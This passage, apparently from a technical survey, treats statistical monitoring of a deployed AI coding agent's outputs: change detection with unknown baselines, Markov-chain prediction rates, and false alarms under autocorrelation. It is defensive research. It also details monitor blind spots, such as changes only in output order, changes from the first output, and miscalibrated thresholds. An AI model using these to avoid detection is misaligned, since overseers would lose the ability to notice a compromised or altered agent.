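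In their simulations with 100 simultaneous data streams, delays were much shorter when the method's prediction from a window allowed for uncertainty in the estimate than when it treated the estimate as exact. With class counts, the corresponding choice is between an add-constant estimator and raw frequencies, which would give probability zero to any class missing from the window. All of these results assume that the monitor knows the baseline exactly.

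Malik (2021), in *Sequential Change Detection through Empirical Distribution and Universal Codes*, worked with R. K. Bansal on the case in which the monitor knows neither distribution. Their test is for i.i.d. outputs. The monitor estimates the baseline by raw frequencies from n₀ training outputs, which must contain no change. It then looks at every segment that ends with the latest output and compares two lengths. One is the total surprisal of the segment under p̂, and the other is its length L under a universal code, such as one based on the KT estimator, which needs no prior knowledge of q. The monitor raises an alarm if, for some segment of l outputs,

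−ln p̂(segment) − L(segment) − lλ ≥ ln γ,

where γ now sets the threshold. This is similar to the atypicality rule of Høst-Madsen and colleagues, but with a fixed handicap of λ nats per output. The handicap keeps the statistic from climbing when the baseline is slightly wrong. In normal operation the statistic drifts at a rate of D(p‖p̂) − λ, and after a change at D(q‖p̂) − λ, so the test works only if

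D(p‖p̂) < λ < D(q‖p̂).

The operator has to choose λ without knowing either limit. The proof that the test is asymptotically optimal uses a formula for λ that contains q, so the formula doesn't help in practice. It makes more sense to treat λ as the size of the smallest change worth detecting. *Sequential Change Detection under Markov Setup with Unknown Pre-change and Post-change Distributions* (Gulaguli, Singh and Bansal, 2025) extends the test to Markov chains and assumes that every possible change exceeds some minimum divergence.

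For a sufficiently high threshold, Malik gives the delay as ln γ/(D(q‖p̂) − λ). Suppose the coding agent's baseline estimate is accurate and λ is 0.03. With a known baseline, the run length is at least γ(e^λ − 1), so a run length of one million requires ln γ = 17.3, and the formula gives a delay of about 620 outputs. But the code also has to estimate q from the segment. Over 1,400 outputs, a KT code for ten classes uses about 22 nats more on average than a code designed for q, so the statistic takes roughly 1,400 outputs to reach the threshold. This extra length becomes negligible relative to ln γ at very high thresholds, but here it more than doubles the delay.

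With an estimated baseline, the guaranteed run length becomes

γ / (1/(e^(λ − ln β) − 1) + ε₀γ).

Here ε₀ is the chance that the training sample is misleading, meaning that some class's estimate is off by more than a tolerance δ, and β = p_min/(p_min − δ), where p_min is the probability of the rarest class. This expression never exceeds 1/ε₀, however high the threshold. To guarantee a run length of one million, the operator needs a training sample with less than a one in a million chance of being misleading. The cap arises because the proof counts every misleading sample as a false alarm. If the sample is not misleading, the run length still grows in proportion to γ.

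The bound also requires ln β to be smaller than λ. With λ = 0.03 and web fetches at 0.5%, this means estimating every class's probability to within 0.00015. For shell commands, two standard deviations of the estimate are this small only after 37 million outputs. A separate tolerance for each class would reduce this to about 900,000, still 500 times the 1,800 outputs that gave a small average error. The proof allows for the worst-estimated class in every segment, but the drift depends on an average over classes, so the true requirement is probably much lower.

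### Confidence sequences

A monitor can also track a range of plausible baseline values instead of a single estimate. A confidence sequence is a series of ranges for an unknown quantity, with a new range computed after every output. With probability at least 1 − α, every range in the series contains the true value. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation*, propose a monitor that starts a new confidence sequence at every output and raises an alarm when the current ranges have no value in common.

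Suppose the monitor tracks the share of outputs that use the network. The sequence that began at deployment might give a range of 1.2% to 3.2% for this share, while one that began 1,000 outputs ago gives a range of 3.7% to 12.3%. These ranges don't overlap, so either the share has changed or one of the ranges is wrong.

The average run length is at least 1/α. If nothing has changed, a false alarm can occur only if at least one confidence sequence has missed the true value, since otherwise they would all contain it. Each sequence has at most an α chance of ever missing it, and the monitor starts one sequence per output, so a false alarm takes at least 1/α outputs on average. The monitor doesn't need to know p or q, and the outputs may depend on one another if the confidence sequences allow for it. An earlier detector by the same two researchers used sequences that ran backwards in time, which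 in practice required independent outputs and guaranteed only about half the run length.

Shekhar and Ramdas also bound the delay, assuming that outputs after the change are independent. Let u be the number of outputs needed after the change for the widths of the old and new ranges to add up to less than the size of the change. If the first sequence has always contained the old value, the expected delay is at most 3u/(1 − α). But u exists only if the old range was already narrower than the size of the change when the change happened.

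For the average of any quantity between 0 and 1, they give a specific sufficient condition. If the average changes by Δ, the change must come after at least

64 ln(64/(Δ²α))/Δ²

outputs. For network use that rises from 2% to 8%, with a run length of one million, this is about 420,000 outputs, or nearly three months at 200 an hour. The constants are very conservative, and the detector would probably work much earlier.

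Even after that, a monitor that doesn't know the baseline has a larger bound on its detection delay. The bound is of order ln(1/(αK))/K, where K is a divergence. If the monitor knows that the old share was 2%, K is the divergence of the new distribution from the old one, which is 0.053 nats. If it doesn't, K is the divergence of the new distribution from the closest distribution whose share is within Δ/2 of the old one. Here that distribution has a share of 5% and K is only 0.008 nats, so the bound is more than six times larger.

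To limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, an operator can make each new confidence sequence more conservative than the last. For most confidence sequences, the delay in detecting a change then grows with the logarithm of the time before the change.

### Betting on a change

The gambler in the CUSUM proof multiplied the money on the table by q(x)/p(x), but any fair bet would give the same run-length guarantee. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) use a different fair bet to monitor text and images, which have no short list of classes.

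Before each output, the monitor chooses a function f that it expects to be larger after a change than before. When the output x arrives, the return r is f(x) minus the average of f over a calibration set, which is a sample of m outputs from before any change. With a stake s, the money on the table becomes

M ← (1 + M)(1 + s·r),

and the monitor raises an alarm when M reaches 1/α. The stake has to be small enough that no single output can wipe out the money.

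For example, let f be 1 for an output that uses the network and 0 otherwise, with an average of 0.02 over the calibration set and a stake of 0.5. Each network output multiplies the money by 1.49, and every other output multiplies it by 0.99. If 2% of outputs use the network, the average multiplier is exactly 1. If the share rises to 8%, the multipliers raise the logarithm of the money by an average of 0.023 per output. Together with the unit that the gambler adds before each output, this growth takes M from zero to one million in about 450 outputs. A gambler who knew the new share would choose a stake of 3.06. The multipliers would then be 4 and 0.94, the likelihood ratios that CUSUM uses. The logarithm would grow by the full 0.053 per output on average.

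The monitor can learn f as it goes. In one version, it picks a time when a change might have happened, trains a classifier to tell earlier outputs from later ones, and uses the classifier's score as f. In another, a language model reads the outputs and proposes yes-or-no questions whose answers may have changed. The bets remain fair as long as the monitor chooses f before it sees the next output and without using the calibration set.

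The run-length guarantee holds only in the limit as m grows, because a finite calibration set gives a slightly wrong average. Zhou and colleagues found that m = 30 was enough in their tests, but 30 is too few for rare classes. If 2% of outputs use the network, there is a 55% chance that a calibration set of 30 contains none of them. The monitor then takes the average of f to be zero, so network outputs increase its money and no output reduces it. With a stake of 0.5, M would reach one million after roughly a thousand normal outputs.

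In the first of their three experiments, the share of restaurant reviews that mention the ambiance rose from 52% to 88%. The monitor with language-model questions detected the change faster than the other practical methods, and only slightly slower than a monitor that was given the true direction of the change. It soon learned to use the question of whether a review mentions the ambiance. A fixed monitor that scored each review by its similarity to a sentence about ambiance was slow, even though its designers knew what would change.

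The second experiment used bird photographs, in which the share of birds with yellow bills rose from 17% to 64% or the share with white crowns rose from 30% to 95%. An average of two adaptive monitors detected the change fastest in both cases. Both changes are large, with divergences for the changed attribute of between 0.3 and 0.96 nats per output, 5 to 17 times the coding agent's 0.058.

The third came from a deployed system, an AI scribe that drafts clinical notes at the University of California, San Francisco. The researchers built streams from rheumatology notes and doctors' edits in the 60 days before and after a known model update. All the adaptive monitors detected the change substantially faster than the fixed ones. Those that used embeddings (numerical representations of the text) did best, probably because the update changed the overall structure of the drafts. Those that used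 language-model questions were slower but more useful to the hospital's AI team, because they showed that doctors less often had to restructure the notes or delete unnecessary content after the update. This matched what many of the rheumatologists reported.

### Changes soon after deployment

All four remedies need enough outputs from before the change. A training period and Malik's test need a clean training sample, confidence sequences need time to narrow, and betting needs a calibration set.

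A better algorithm can't remove this requirement. Suppose a monitor is given both p and q exactly, but not which of them is the baseline. The first m outputs come from p and all later ones from q. To detect the change, the monitor has to rule out the possibility that every output came from q and the first m looked like p by chance. The later outputs are equally likely under both explanations, so only the first m can distinguish them, and they provide m · D(p‖q) nats of evidence on average. For the coding agent, 13.8 nats takes about 350 outputs before the change, and outputs after the change can't make up a shortfall.

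Huang and Veeravalli (2025), in *Sequential Change Detection for Learning in Piecewise Stationary Bandit Environments*, calculate the trade-off for a change of size Δ in the average of a noisy measurement, when neither the old nor the new average is known. Their guarantee requires the number of observations before the change, m, to exceed m₀ = 8σ²β/Δ², where σ measures the noise and β is the alarm threshold. When the main term of their bound applies, the delay d satisfies

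1/m + 1/d = 1/m₀.

The formula treats the two samples alike because the monitor compares two averages, and the one from the smaller sample contributes most of the uncertainty. For a change of one standard deviation, a horizon of 10,000 observations and a 1% chance of a false alarm, m₀ is 596:

| Observations before the change | Bound on the delay |
|---|---|
| 650 | 7,100 |
| 800 | 2,300 |
| 1,200 | 1,200 |
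| 2,400 | 790 |
| 5,000 | 680 |

With a known baseline, the paper's bound on detection delay is 141 observations if the delay may exceed the bound 1% of the time. Simulated delays with an unknown baseline were well below their bounds, so the table overstates how much delay is added by not knowing the baseline.

Moen (2025), in *A grid-based methodology for fast online changepoint detection*, proves a similar result for a detector that saves memory by checking only a small set of possible change times. The detector's delay grows at the best possible rate, but the guarantee applies only if the time before the change is at least twice the guaranteed delay.

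If an attacker has already compromised the agent when the monitor starts, m is zero and the stream contains no evidence of a change. The operator then needs a baseline from another source, such as a reference sample from an earlier deployment.

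## Learning the distribution when outputs depend on earlier ones

Most of the error rates so far assume that outputs are i.i.d., but a deployed language model's outputs usually aren't, for reasons that Xie lists. The model reads the earlier turns of a conversation before it writes the next one. It also receives results from tools, so a failed test leads to another edit. Users adapt to the answers they get. Someone who is refused may rephrase the request and ask again, which makes a second refusal more likely than usual. Xie therefore treats each response as a draw from a distribution that depends on the current prompt and everything recorded before it, including feedback from users and tools.

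With i.i.d. outputs, the long-run frequencies of the classes are also the right prediction for the next output. With dependent outputs these are two different things to learn. Suppose a coding agent with three output classes, read (R), edit (E) and run code (X), produces these 20 outputs:

R R E X E X R R E X R E X R R R E X E X

Reads make up 40% of the log, and edits and runs 30% each. The agent ran its code after every edit. If it had saved all six runs for the end, the frequencies would be the same, and a monitor that only counted classes couldn't detect the difference.

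### Counting transitions

The simplest model of dependence is a Markov chain, in which the distribution of the next output depends only on the current one. Let Nᵢ be the number of times that class i has occurred with another output after it, and Nᵢⱼ the number of times that class j came immediately after class i. The Laplace estimator for transitions is

M̂(j|i) = (Nᵢⱼ + 1) / (Nᵢ + k).

This is the ordinary Laplace estimator, applied separately to the outputs that follow each class. In the log, eight outputs follow a read, of which four are reads and four are edits. With k = 3, the estimates after a read are (4 + 1)/(8 + 3) = 5/11 for another read, 5/11 for an edit and 1/11 for a run. The other rows work the same way:

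| Current output | Next is a read | Next is an edit | Next is a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read (8 transitions) | 0.455 | 0.455 | 0.091 |
| Edit (6 transitions) | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.778 |
| Run (5 transitions) | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Class counts only | 0.391 | 0.304 | 0.304 |

If the agent now made two edits in a row, the second would have a surprisal of 2.20 nats under the transition estimates and 1.19 nats under the class counts.

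The method extends to chains of order m, in which the next output depends on the last m. Ryabko treats such a chain as kᵐ separate i.i.d. sources, one for each possible history of m outputs. His example is the sequence OOIOIIOOIIIOIO with m = 2. The letters that followed IO are I, O and I, so after the final IO the Laplace estimate for an I is (2 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 3/5, even though the two letters are equally common in the whole sequence. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) sets out a Bayesian justification for the method. If the distribution after each history is an independent draw from the uniform prior, no other predictor has a smaller expected log-loss.

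The drawback is that the number of probabilities to learn grows quickly with the order of the chain. With ten classes, an i.i.d. stream has 9 free probabilities, a chain of order 1 has 90, and a chain of order 2 has 900.

### Predicting one output or learning the whole table

The usual measure of prediction error covers only the transition probabilities out of the current output's class. It is the KL divergence between the true distribution of the next output's class and the monitor's estimate, averaged over possible streams. Rare classes contribute little to this average because the current output is seldom in one.

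Learning the whole table of transitions is harder. Hao, Orlitsky and Pichapati (2018), in *On Learning Markov Chains*, measure the error in the worst row. If the chain is unrestricted, the worst-case error stays at ln k, the same as for a uniform guess, however long the stream is, because the stream may never visit some class. If every transition probability is at least δ, the worst row's error is at most about (k − 1)/(2nδ) for large n. The average error over rows, weighted by how often each class occurs, is then about k(k − 1)/(2n). With ten classes, δ = 0.01 and 10,000 outputs, the bound on the worst row's error is about 0.045 nats and the average error is about 0.0045 nats.

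*Prediction from compression for models with infinite memory* (Han, Jiang and Wu, 2024) gives the extreme example of a chain that hardly ever moves. Its next output is easy to predict, since it will almost certainly equal the current one, but its transition probabilities are impossible to estimate. A monitor that freezes its baseline after training can have a similar problem. If the agent spent the entire training period on one kind of work, the frozen transition table may predict the next output very well during that work but be useless once the agent moves on to something else. A monitor that keeps learning can at least correct the table.

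### The best possible rates

For i.i.d. outputs, the best worst-case error is of order k/n. A Markov chain has k(k − 1) free probabilities, so one might expect k²/n, but the true rate is slower. Falahatgar, Orlitsky and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Markov distributions*, found that for two classes it is of order (ln ln n)/n. For three or more classes, up to a number of order √n, Han, Jana and Wu (2022), in *Optimal prediction of Markov chains with and without spectral gap*, proved that the best rate is of order

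(k²/n) ln(n/k²).

Both results assume the chain is stationary, meaning its first output already follows the long-run frequencies. They don't assume that the influence of earlier outputs fades quickly.

Hao and colleagues earlier gave an upper bound of order k² (ln ln n)/n for any number of classes. This bound contradicts the later result when there are three or more classes. Han, Jana and Wu explain that the proof of the earlier bound relies on implicit assumptions about how quickly the influence of the chain's past states fades.

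### Chains that stay put and then leave

The extra logarithm comes from chains that spend most of the record in one state. Han, Jana and Wu construct one with three states. From state 1, the chain moves to state 2 or state 3 with probability 1/n each, and otherwise stays. From state 2 or 3, it returns to state 1 with probability 1/n, switches between 2 and 3 with an unknown probability p, and otherwise stays. An agent might behave like this if it checked a server for hours and then started a task of only edits and test runs.

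In about 15% of records, the chain starts in state 1, stays there for t outputs, and then leaves without returning. In these records, t is roughly uniform between 1 and n − 1. The first t outputs contain no information about p. Each later transition is like one toss of a coin with bias p, and the best estimate from m tosses has an error of order 1/m. Averaging over t gives an error of about

(1/n)(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n − 1)) ≈ (ln n)/n.

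For n = 1,000 the sum in brackets is about 7.5. A change of state within the last 10 outputs is unlikely, but it leaves the monitor with very little data. A change between 100 and 1,000 outputs ago is much more likely and does much less harm. These two ranges and the one between them contribute about equally to the average, so the sum grows with the logarithm of n.

For larger k, Han, Jana and Wu replace states 2 and 3 with a chain of k − 1 states. The monitor has to predict this chain after a random number of observations, from almost none to almost n. Its error is therefore roughly the average of the errors it would make while learning the chain from scratch.

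Two classes are easier because a chain that leaves one class can only go to the other. The difficult records are those in which, for example, an agent has made only reads and then ℓ edits in a row. Only edits have followed edits so far, so the Laplace estimate of the probability of a return to reading is 1/(ℓ + 1). If the agent never returns, the resulting loss is about 1/ℓ nats, and averaging over ℓ gives (ln n)/n again. For records with at most one change of class, Falahatgar and colleagues add 1/ln n to each count instead of 1, which makes the loss negligible if the agent never returns. If the true probability of a return is around 1/ℓ, the estimate is too small by a factor of about ln n, and the logarithm of that factor produces the ln ln n in the rate. For a million outputs, ln n is 13.8 and ln ln n is 2.6.

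### Averaging over recent windows

Han, Jana and Wu attain the best rate for three or more classes by applying the Laplace estimator for transitions to the last t outputs, for every t from 1 to n, and averaging the n predictions. The 20-output log ends in a run, and the ordinary estimates for the next output are 0.50 for a read, 0.375 for an edit and 0.125 for another run. The averaged estimates are 0.41, 0.39 and 0.20. Short windows contain few earlier runs, so their predictions are close to uniform and pull the average toward uniform. Each prediction takes on the order of nk steps, which is trivial for a monitor with ten classes.

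The proof that this works has three steps. First, KL divergence is convex, so the error of an average prediction is at most the average of the separate errors. Second, in a stationary chain the last t outputs have the same joint distribution as the first t. The estimate from the last t outputs therefore has the same expected error as the monitor had when it had seen only t outputs, and the average of these errors is at most about the total regret divided by n. Third, the total regret of the Laplace estimator for transitions, compared with the best fixed table of transition probabilities, is at most

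k(k − 1) [ln(1 + (n − 1)/(k(k − 1))) + 1] + ln k

for every sequence of n outputs. For i.i.d. outputs, this kind of averaging argument gives a bound that is too large by a logarithmic factor. For Markov chains with at least three classes the logarithm is unavoidable, so the argument gives the right order.

The bound has explicit constants. For ten classes, in nats per output:

| Outputs seen, n | Laplace, i.i.d. stream, worst case | Averaged Laplace for transitions, guarantee |
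|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0090 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 0.0009 | 0.052 |
| 100,000 | 0.00009 | 0.0072 |

To guarantee an average error below 0.058 nats, the size of the coding agent's change in network use, the monitor needs about 8,700 outputs if they form a Markov chain, compared with 150 if they are i.i.d. Both guarantees are for the error averaged over possible streams. Van der Hoeven and colleagues leave high-probability bounds for Markov chains to future work.

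The second step of the proof needs a stationary chain, and a coding agent's session probably isn't one, since it is likely to begin with a read or a search. Han, Jana and Wu say it is unclear whether their rate holds for other starting points. The regret bound does hold for them, so it still limits the total log-loss.

They also left open whether the averaging is necessary when there are three or more classes and no assumption about memory. They didn't know whether the ordinary Laplace estimator for transitions, or any estimator that adds a different constant, attains the best rate in that case. The question still appears to be open. In *Polynomial-Time Minimax Prediction for Stationary Renewal Processes*, Chen and Ma (2026) still cite the averaged version for Markov chains and prove that averaging is essential in a related problem.

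Chen and Ma study renewal processes, which are yes/no streams with independent random gaps between one yes and the next. Suppose a yes occurs exactly once every L outputs, and L is much larger than n. Most records of n outputs then contain only noes, and the chance that the next output is a yes is tiny. Without averaging, their predictor gives a yes a probability of 1/2, an error of nearly ln 2 = 0.69 nats, and a larger n doesn't help if L grows too. This doesn't answer the question about Markov chains, because a renewal process can have unlimited memory and the predictor is different.

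### The role of the spectral gap

If slow chains cause the extra logarithm, it should disappear for chains whose state quickly becomes nearly independent of the starting state. The spectral gap measures this speed. The matrix of transition probabilities has a largest eigenvalue of 1, and the gap is 1 minus the largest absolute value among the other eigenvalues. It ranges from 0 for a chain that never moves to 1 for an i.i.d. stream.

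With two classes, the other eigenvalue is 1 minus the sum of the two switching probabilities. If an agent switches between reading and editing with probability 0.1 in each direction, this eigenvalue is 0.8 and the gap is 0.2. The influence of the current output on a prediction t steps ahead shrinks in proportion to 0.8ᵗ, so after ten outputs about 11% of it is left. Long-run frequencies also take longer to learn. In this example, the variance of the observed share of reads is about nine times what it would be for an i.i.d. stream, so 9,000 outputs are only as informative about that share as 1,000 independent ones.

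Han, Jana and Wu prove that the ordinary Laplace estimator for transitions, applied to the whole record, has an error of order k²/n if the gap is at least of order (ln k/k)^(1/4). The estimator needs no averaging, and the error has no logarithmic factor. A weaker condition on the gap is enough if k is at least of order (ln n)⁶, but (ln n)⁶ is about 600,000 for 10,000 outputs. For any fixed number of classes, an error of order 1/n is possible if and only if the gap stays above some positive constant as n grows. In the three-state example above, the gap is of order 1/n, so the chain's memory is about as long as the record.

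These results cover only reversible chains, which have the same statistics forwards and backwards. The agent in the log doesn't look reversible, since it went from an edit to a run six times and from a run to an edit only twice. Han, Jana and Wu mention a more general quantity, the pseudo spectral gap, that can describe non-reversible chains, but they don't extend their upper bounds to it.

An operator also has to estimate the gap. According to *Minimax optimality of deep neural networks on dependent data via PAC-Bayes bounds* (2024), a single record can give an estimate within 50% if its length is on the order of 1/(γ³π) outputs, apart from logarithmic factors, where γ is the gap and π is the long-run frequency of the rarest class. If web fetches are the rarest class, at 0.5% of outputs, this is 25,000 outputs for a gap of 0.2 and 1.6 million for a gap of 0.05, before constants and logarithms.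 Slower chains have smaller gaps, so they need longer records. With infinitely many states, estimating the gap seems to be impossible in general.

The average mixing time measures memory from a typical starting state instead of the worst one. It may be much shorter than the worst-case mixing time, but *On the Impossibility of Estimating the Average Mixing Time* (2026) proves limits on how well anyone can estimate it from a single stationary record.

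### Longer and hidden memory

An agent's next step often depends on more than its last one. For chains of order m ≥ 2, Han, Jana and Wu give the best rate as

(kᵐ⁺¹/n) ln(n/kᵐ⁺¹),

up to constants that depend on m. Each extra step of memory therefore requires roughly k times as many outputs. With ten classes and 10,000 outputs, and ignoring the constants, the rate is 0.046 nats for m = 1 and 0.23 for m = 2. Even with only two classes, the rate for a second-order chain is (ln n)/n, so the better rate of (ln ln n)/n is peculiar to chains of order 1.

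An agent's outputs may also depend on a phase of work that the monitor can't observe, such as exploring or debugging. If the phase follows a Markov chain and each output depends only on the current phase, the stream is a hidden Markov model. Old outputs can then still help identify the current phase, so no fixed number of recent outputs is enough. Han, Jiang and Wu extend the averaging argument to this case by adding a term for the information about the next output that older outputs provide beyond what recent ones do. For a small, fixed number of phases and classes, the best rate is again (ln n)/n. Their optimal algorithm runs in polynomial time in that case, but the exponent grows with the number of phases and classes, so the algorithm is practical only when both numbers are very small.

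For renewal processes, the best rate is much slower, of order 1/√n. A monitor might use such a process to model the gaps between network commands, if the length of one gap doesn't affect the next. Han, Jiang and Wu proved this rate but had no efficient algorithm that attains it. Chen and Ma found one, and their bound on its error is about 0.10 nats after 1,000 outputs and 0.028 after 10,000. The algorithm needs on the order of n³ arithmetic operations, where n³ is a trillion for 10,000 outputs, and Chen and Ma don't claim that it is fast enough for large streams.

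### What no predictor can do

All of these rates assume that outputs depend on earlier ones in a particular way. Without such an assumption, as Ryabko describes, every predictor keeps making errors above a fixed size on some stationary ergodic source.

Suppose, for example, that an agent reads files in runs. After each read, it reads another file with probability 1/2, and otherwise ends the run with either an edit or a test and starts a new run. The choice between an edit and a test depends only on the number of reads in the run, and follows a fixed, infinite list that the monitor doesn't know. The list might specify an edit after one read, a test after two, a test after three, and so on.

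After r reads, the correct prediction is 1/2 for another read and 1/2 for whatever the list specifies at r. If no earlier run has ended at that length, the monitor hasn't observed that entry. Whatever it predicts, at least one of the two possible entries gives an error of at least ½ ln 2 ≈ 0.35 nats. Runs longer than any before will keep occurring, so the monitor will keep reaching entries it hasn't observed. For any predictor, a list chosen at random will produce errors of this size infinitely often.

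But these errors become rare. The longest run is about 10 reads in the first 1,000 outputs and about 20 in the first million, so the monitor has to guess only a few dozen times in a million outputs. Its average error over time can still go to zero.

To achieve this for every stationary ergodic source, Ryabko mixes KT estimators of all orders, with weights of 0.37 for order 0, 0.13 for order 1, 0.07 for order 2 and so on. If the stream is a second-order chain, the mixture gives the sequence at least 0.07 times the probability that the second-order estimator gives it. Not knowing the order therefore adds at most 2.7 nats to the total log-loss, however long the stream is.

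This convergence has no guaranteed speed. *Markov Processes* notes that for any estimator and any n, there is an ergodic Markov source on which the estimator is likely to perform poorly after n outputs. When the memory length is unknown, a natural approach is to fit a chain whose order grows in proportion to ln n. This works in the long run but may not be best for a record of a given length. With ten classes, there are 10,000 possible histories of length four, so a monitor that has seen 10,000 outputs could in practice hardly use more than the last one or two outputs.

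## False alarms and delays when outputs are dependent

Many alarm thresholds are calculated as if outputs were independent. If each output tends to resemble the one before it, such a threshold can produce over a hundred times as many false alarms as the operator planned for. If outputs tend to alternate, the monitor may raise no alarm even after a real change.

### How correlation changes the variance of a frequency

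Suppose an agent only reads and edits files, and switches from one to the other with probability s after each output. In the long run, half of its outputs are reads. If we write 1 for a read and 0 for an edit, the correlation between one output and the next is r = 1 − 2s, and the correlation between outputs h steps apart is rʰ. With s = 0.1, as in the previous section's example, r is 0.8.

A frequency monitor compares the share of reads in a window of n outputs with one half. The variance of this share is 1/n² times the sum of the covariances of all pairs of outputs in the window, including each output paired with itself. Each output has variance 1/4, and 2(n − h) ordered pairs lie h steps apart, so

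variance = (1/(4n)) · [1 + 2 Σ (1 − h/n) rʰ],

with the sum running from h = 1 to n − 1. The factor 1/(4n) is the variance for i.i.d. outputs. In a long window, 1 − h/n is close to 1 for every lag at which rʰ still matters, and r + r² + r³ + … = r/(1 − r). The bracket therefore approaches

1 + 2r/(1 − r) = (1 + r)/(1 − r).

At r = 0.8 this is 9. (For n = 1,000 the exact value is 8.96.)

Suppose the monitor raises an alarm when the share of reads in a window of 1,000 outputs is more than three standard deviations from one half. For i.i.d. outputs the standard deviation is 1.58 percentage points, so the limits are 45.3% and 54.7%, and a normal window falls outside them 0.27% of the time. At r = 0.8 the true standard deviation is three times as large, so the limits are only one standard deviation from the mean and about 32% of normal windows fall outside them. At 200 outputs an hour, this produces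 a false alarm every 16 hours on average, instead of the 77 days the operator would expect if outputs were i.i.d.

| Correlation r | Variance factor | Actual rate of a nominal 0.27% alarm |
|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0.11 | practically zero |
| −0.5 | 0.33 | less than 1 in a million |
| 0 | 1 | 0.27% |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 8.3% |
| 0.8 | 9 | 32% |
| 0.9 | 19 | 49% |

The same factor applies to any two-class Markov chain, with r equal to 1 minus the sum of the two switching probabilities, so it covers a rare class that comes in bursts. Suppose 2% of an agent's outputs use the network, and each of these is followed by another with probability 0.51. Then r is 0.5, and the variance of the share of outputs that use the network is three times its i.i.d. value.

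Such bursts also affect CUSUM. In the earlier example, each network output adds 1.39 to the running total, so ten in a row push it past the threshold of 13.8, whatever its value was before. If outputs were independent, a given ten outputs would all use the network with probability of about 1 in 10¹⁷. When they come in bursts, a new burst starts about once in 102 outputs, and 0.23% of bursts last ten outputs or more. The agent therefore sets off a false alarm at least once in about 44,000 outputs, although the threshold guarantees an average run length of one million for i.i.d. outputs.

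### Missed changes

Now suppose the agent switches between reads and edits with probability 0.9 at each step. Then r is −0.8, and the variance of the share of reads is one-ninth of its i.i.d. value, so the limits of 45.3% and 54.7% are nine true standard deviations from the mean.

If the share of reads rises to 54% and r stays the same, the change is more than seven true standard deviations, but the new share is still inside the limits. Only about 8% of windows cross the upper limit, so the mean delay is about 13 windows, or 13,000 outputs. Limits based on the true variance, 48.4% and 51.6%, would almost always detect the change in the first full window.

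A frequency monitor can't detect a change that affects only the order of outputs, as the log in the last section showed. For example, the agent with r = 0.8 might start to choose between reads and edits at random. Reads would still make up half of its outputs, but the variance factor would fall from 9 to 1. The alarm, which had been going off in a third of all windows, would almost stop, and that drop would be the only sign of the change.

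### Wider thresholds

An operator who knows r can multiply the distance between the mean and each limit by the square root of (1 + r)/(1 − r), which is 3 at r = 0.8. This restores the false-alarm rate of 0.27%, but the monitor then needs windows nine times as long to detect a change of the same size.

*The Effect of Autocorrelation on the Shewhart-RZ Control Chart* (2021) shows how autocorrelation can delay detection in industrial quality control, using a chart that tracks the ratio of two measurements and averages 200 samples between false alarms. In one set of conditions, with ten observations per sample, the chart took an average of 4 samples to detect a 10% change when the autocorrelation was 0.1, and 27 samples when it was 0.7.

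Using only every tenth output is simpler but slightly less efficient. At r = 0.8, outputs ten steps apart have a correlation of 0.11, which gives a variance factor of 1.24. But the monitor then has a tenth of the data, so the variance of the share is 12.4 times the i.i.d. value for the full stream, compared with 9 times when the monitor uses every output.

A CUSUM threshold needs a different correction. Nie and Yue (2026), in *Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features*, compute a score from each sliding window of sensor readings and apply CUSUM to the scores. To keep the probability of a false alarm within N windows below α, they use a threshold of at least

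C · (σ²/γ) · ln(N(N + 1)/(2α)),

where σ² measures how much one score can fluctuate, γ is the gap between the average scores before and after the change (less an allowance for estimation error), and C accounts for dependence. C is 1 for independent scores. If scores are independent once they are more than q steps apart, C = q + 1 is enough. C also multiplies the main terms of their bound on the detection delay.

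To prove this, Nie and Yue assign the scores to q + 1 groups in rotation. Any two scores in the same group are at least q + 1 steps apart and therefore independent, so the usual bound applies to each group's total. Hölder's inequality then covers the worst case, in which all the groups fluctuate together.

Overlapping windows create this kind of dependence even when the outputs are i.i.d. Suppose each window covers 100 outputs and a new window starts every 10 outputs. Neighbouring windows then share 90 outputs, and windows share none once they are ten or more windows apart, so q is 9 and C is 10. If outputs up to 20 outputs apart also depend on one another, C rises to 12.

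The factor of 10 is exact for window averages of i.i.d. outputs. The correlations between a window and the next nine fall from 0.9 to 0.1 in steps of 0.1, so the variance factor is 1 + 2 × 4.5 = 10. An operator who treated these windows as independent would set the threshold ten times too low. The correct threshold lengthens the delay, counted in windows, by a factor of about ten, but windows also arrive ten times as often as they would without overlap. The bound on the delay, counted in outputs, is therefore about the same with or without overlap.

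The rule fits a Markov chain less well because the correlation never reaches zero. At r = 0.8, the correlation first falls below 1% for outputs 21 steps apart. If the operator treats it as zero from there on, q is 20 and the rule gives a factor of 21, more than twice the correct 9.

In practice, Nie and Yue set the threshold by resampling. They take a record of normal scores, join randomly chosen blocks of consecutive scores into many artificial records, and choose the lowest threshold that raises a false alarm in at most a fraction α of them. The blocks preserve short-range dependence, but not patterns longer than a block. In separate simulations in the same paper, thresholds from a standard CUSUM formula were between 2.3 and 8.2 times as high as the ones that produced the required run length, which suggests how much resampling can help.

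### CUSUM with transition probabilities

Wider thresholds prevent false alarms but don't help the monitor detect a change in order. A monitor that models the dependence can do both. If P(j|i) is the probability under the baseline that class j follows class i, and Q(j|i) is the same probability after the change, each output adds

ln(Q(j|i)/P(j|i))

to the CUSUM total. The gambler's argument still guarantees an average run length of at least e^b for a threshold b. Whatever the current class i, the average multiplier for the next bet is Σ P(j|i) · Q(j|i)/P(j|i) = Σ Q(j|i) = 1.

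If the agent with r = 0.8 starts choosing at random, the probability of a switch rises from 0.1 to 0.5. Each output then adds an average of 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) = 0.51 nats. With a threshold of 13.8, the monitor detects the change after about 27 outputs, while the frequency monitor never detects it.

Gulaguli and colleagues treat the harder case in which P and Q are both unknown. They adapt Malik's test, which uses a universal code and a handicap of λ per output, by estimating the baseline from counts of pairs of successive training outputs. The limits on λ are the same as before, except that they are now divergences per output between Markov chains.

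They assume that:

- both chains are stationary and satisfy conditions on how quickly averages settle down;
- outputs after the change are independent of those before it;
- no transition occurs after the change that was impossible before it;
- the training sample contains every possible pair of classes at least once.

The second assumption doesn't hold for an agent that changes mid-session, because its later outputs still depend on the files it has already read or edited. Gulaguli and colleagues suggest a way to relax this assumption in future work.

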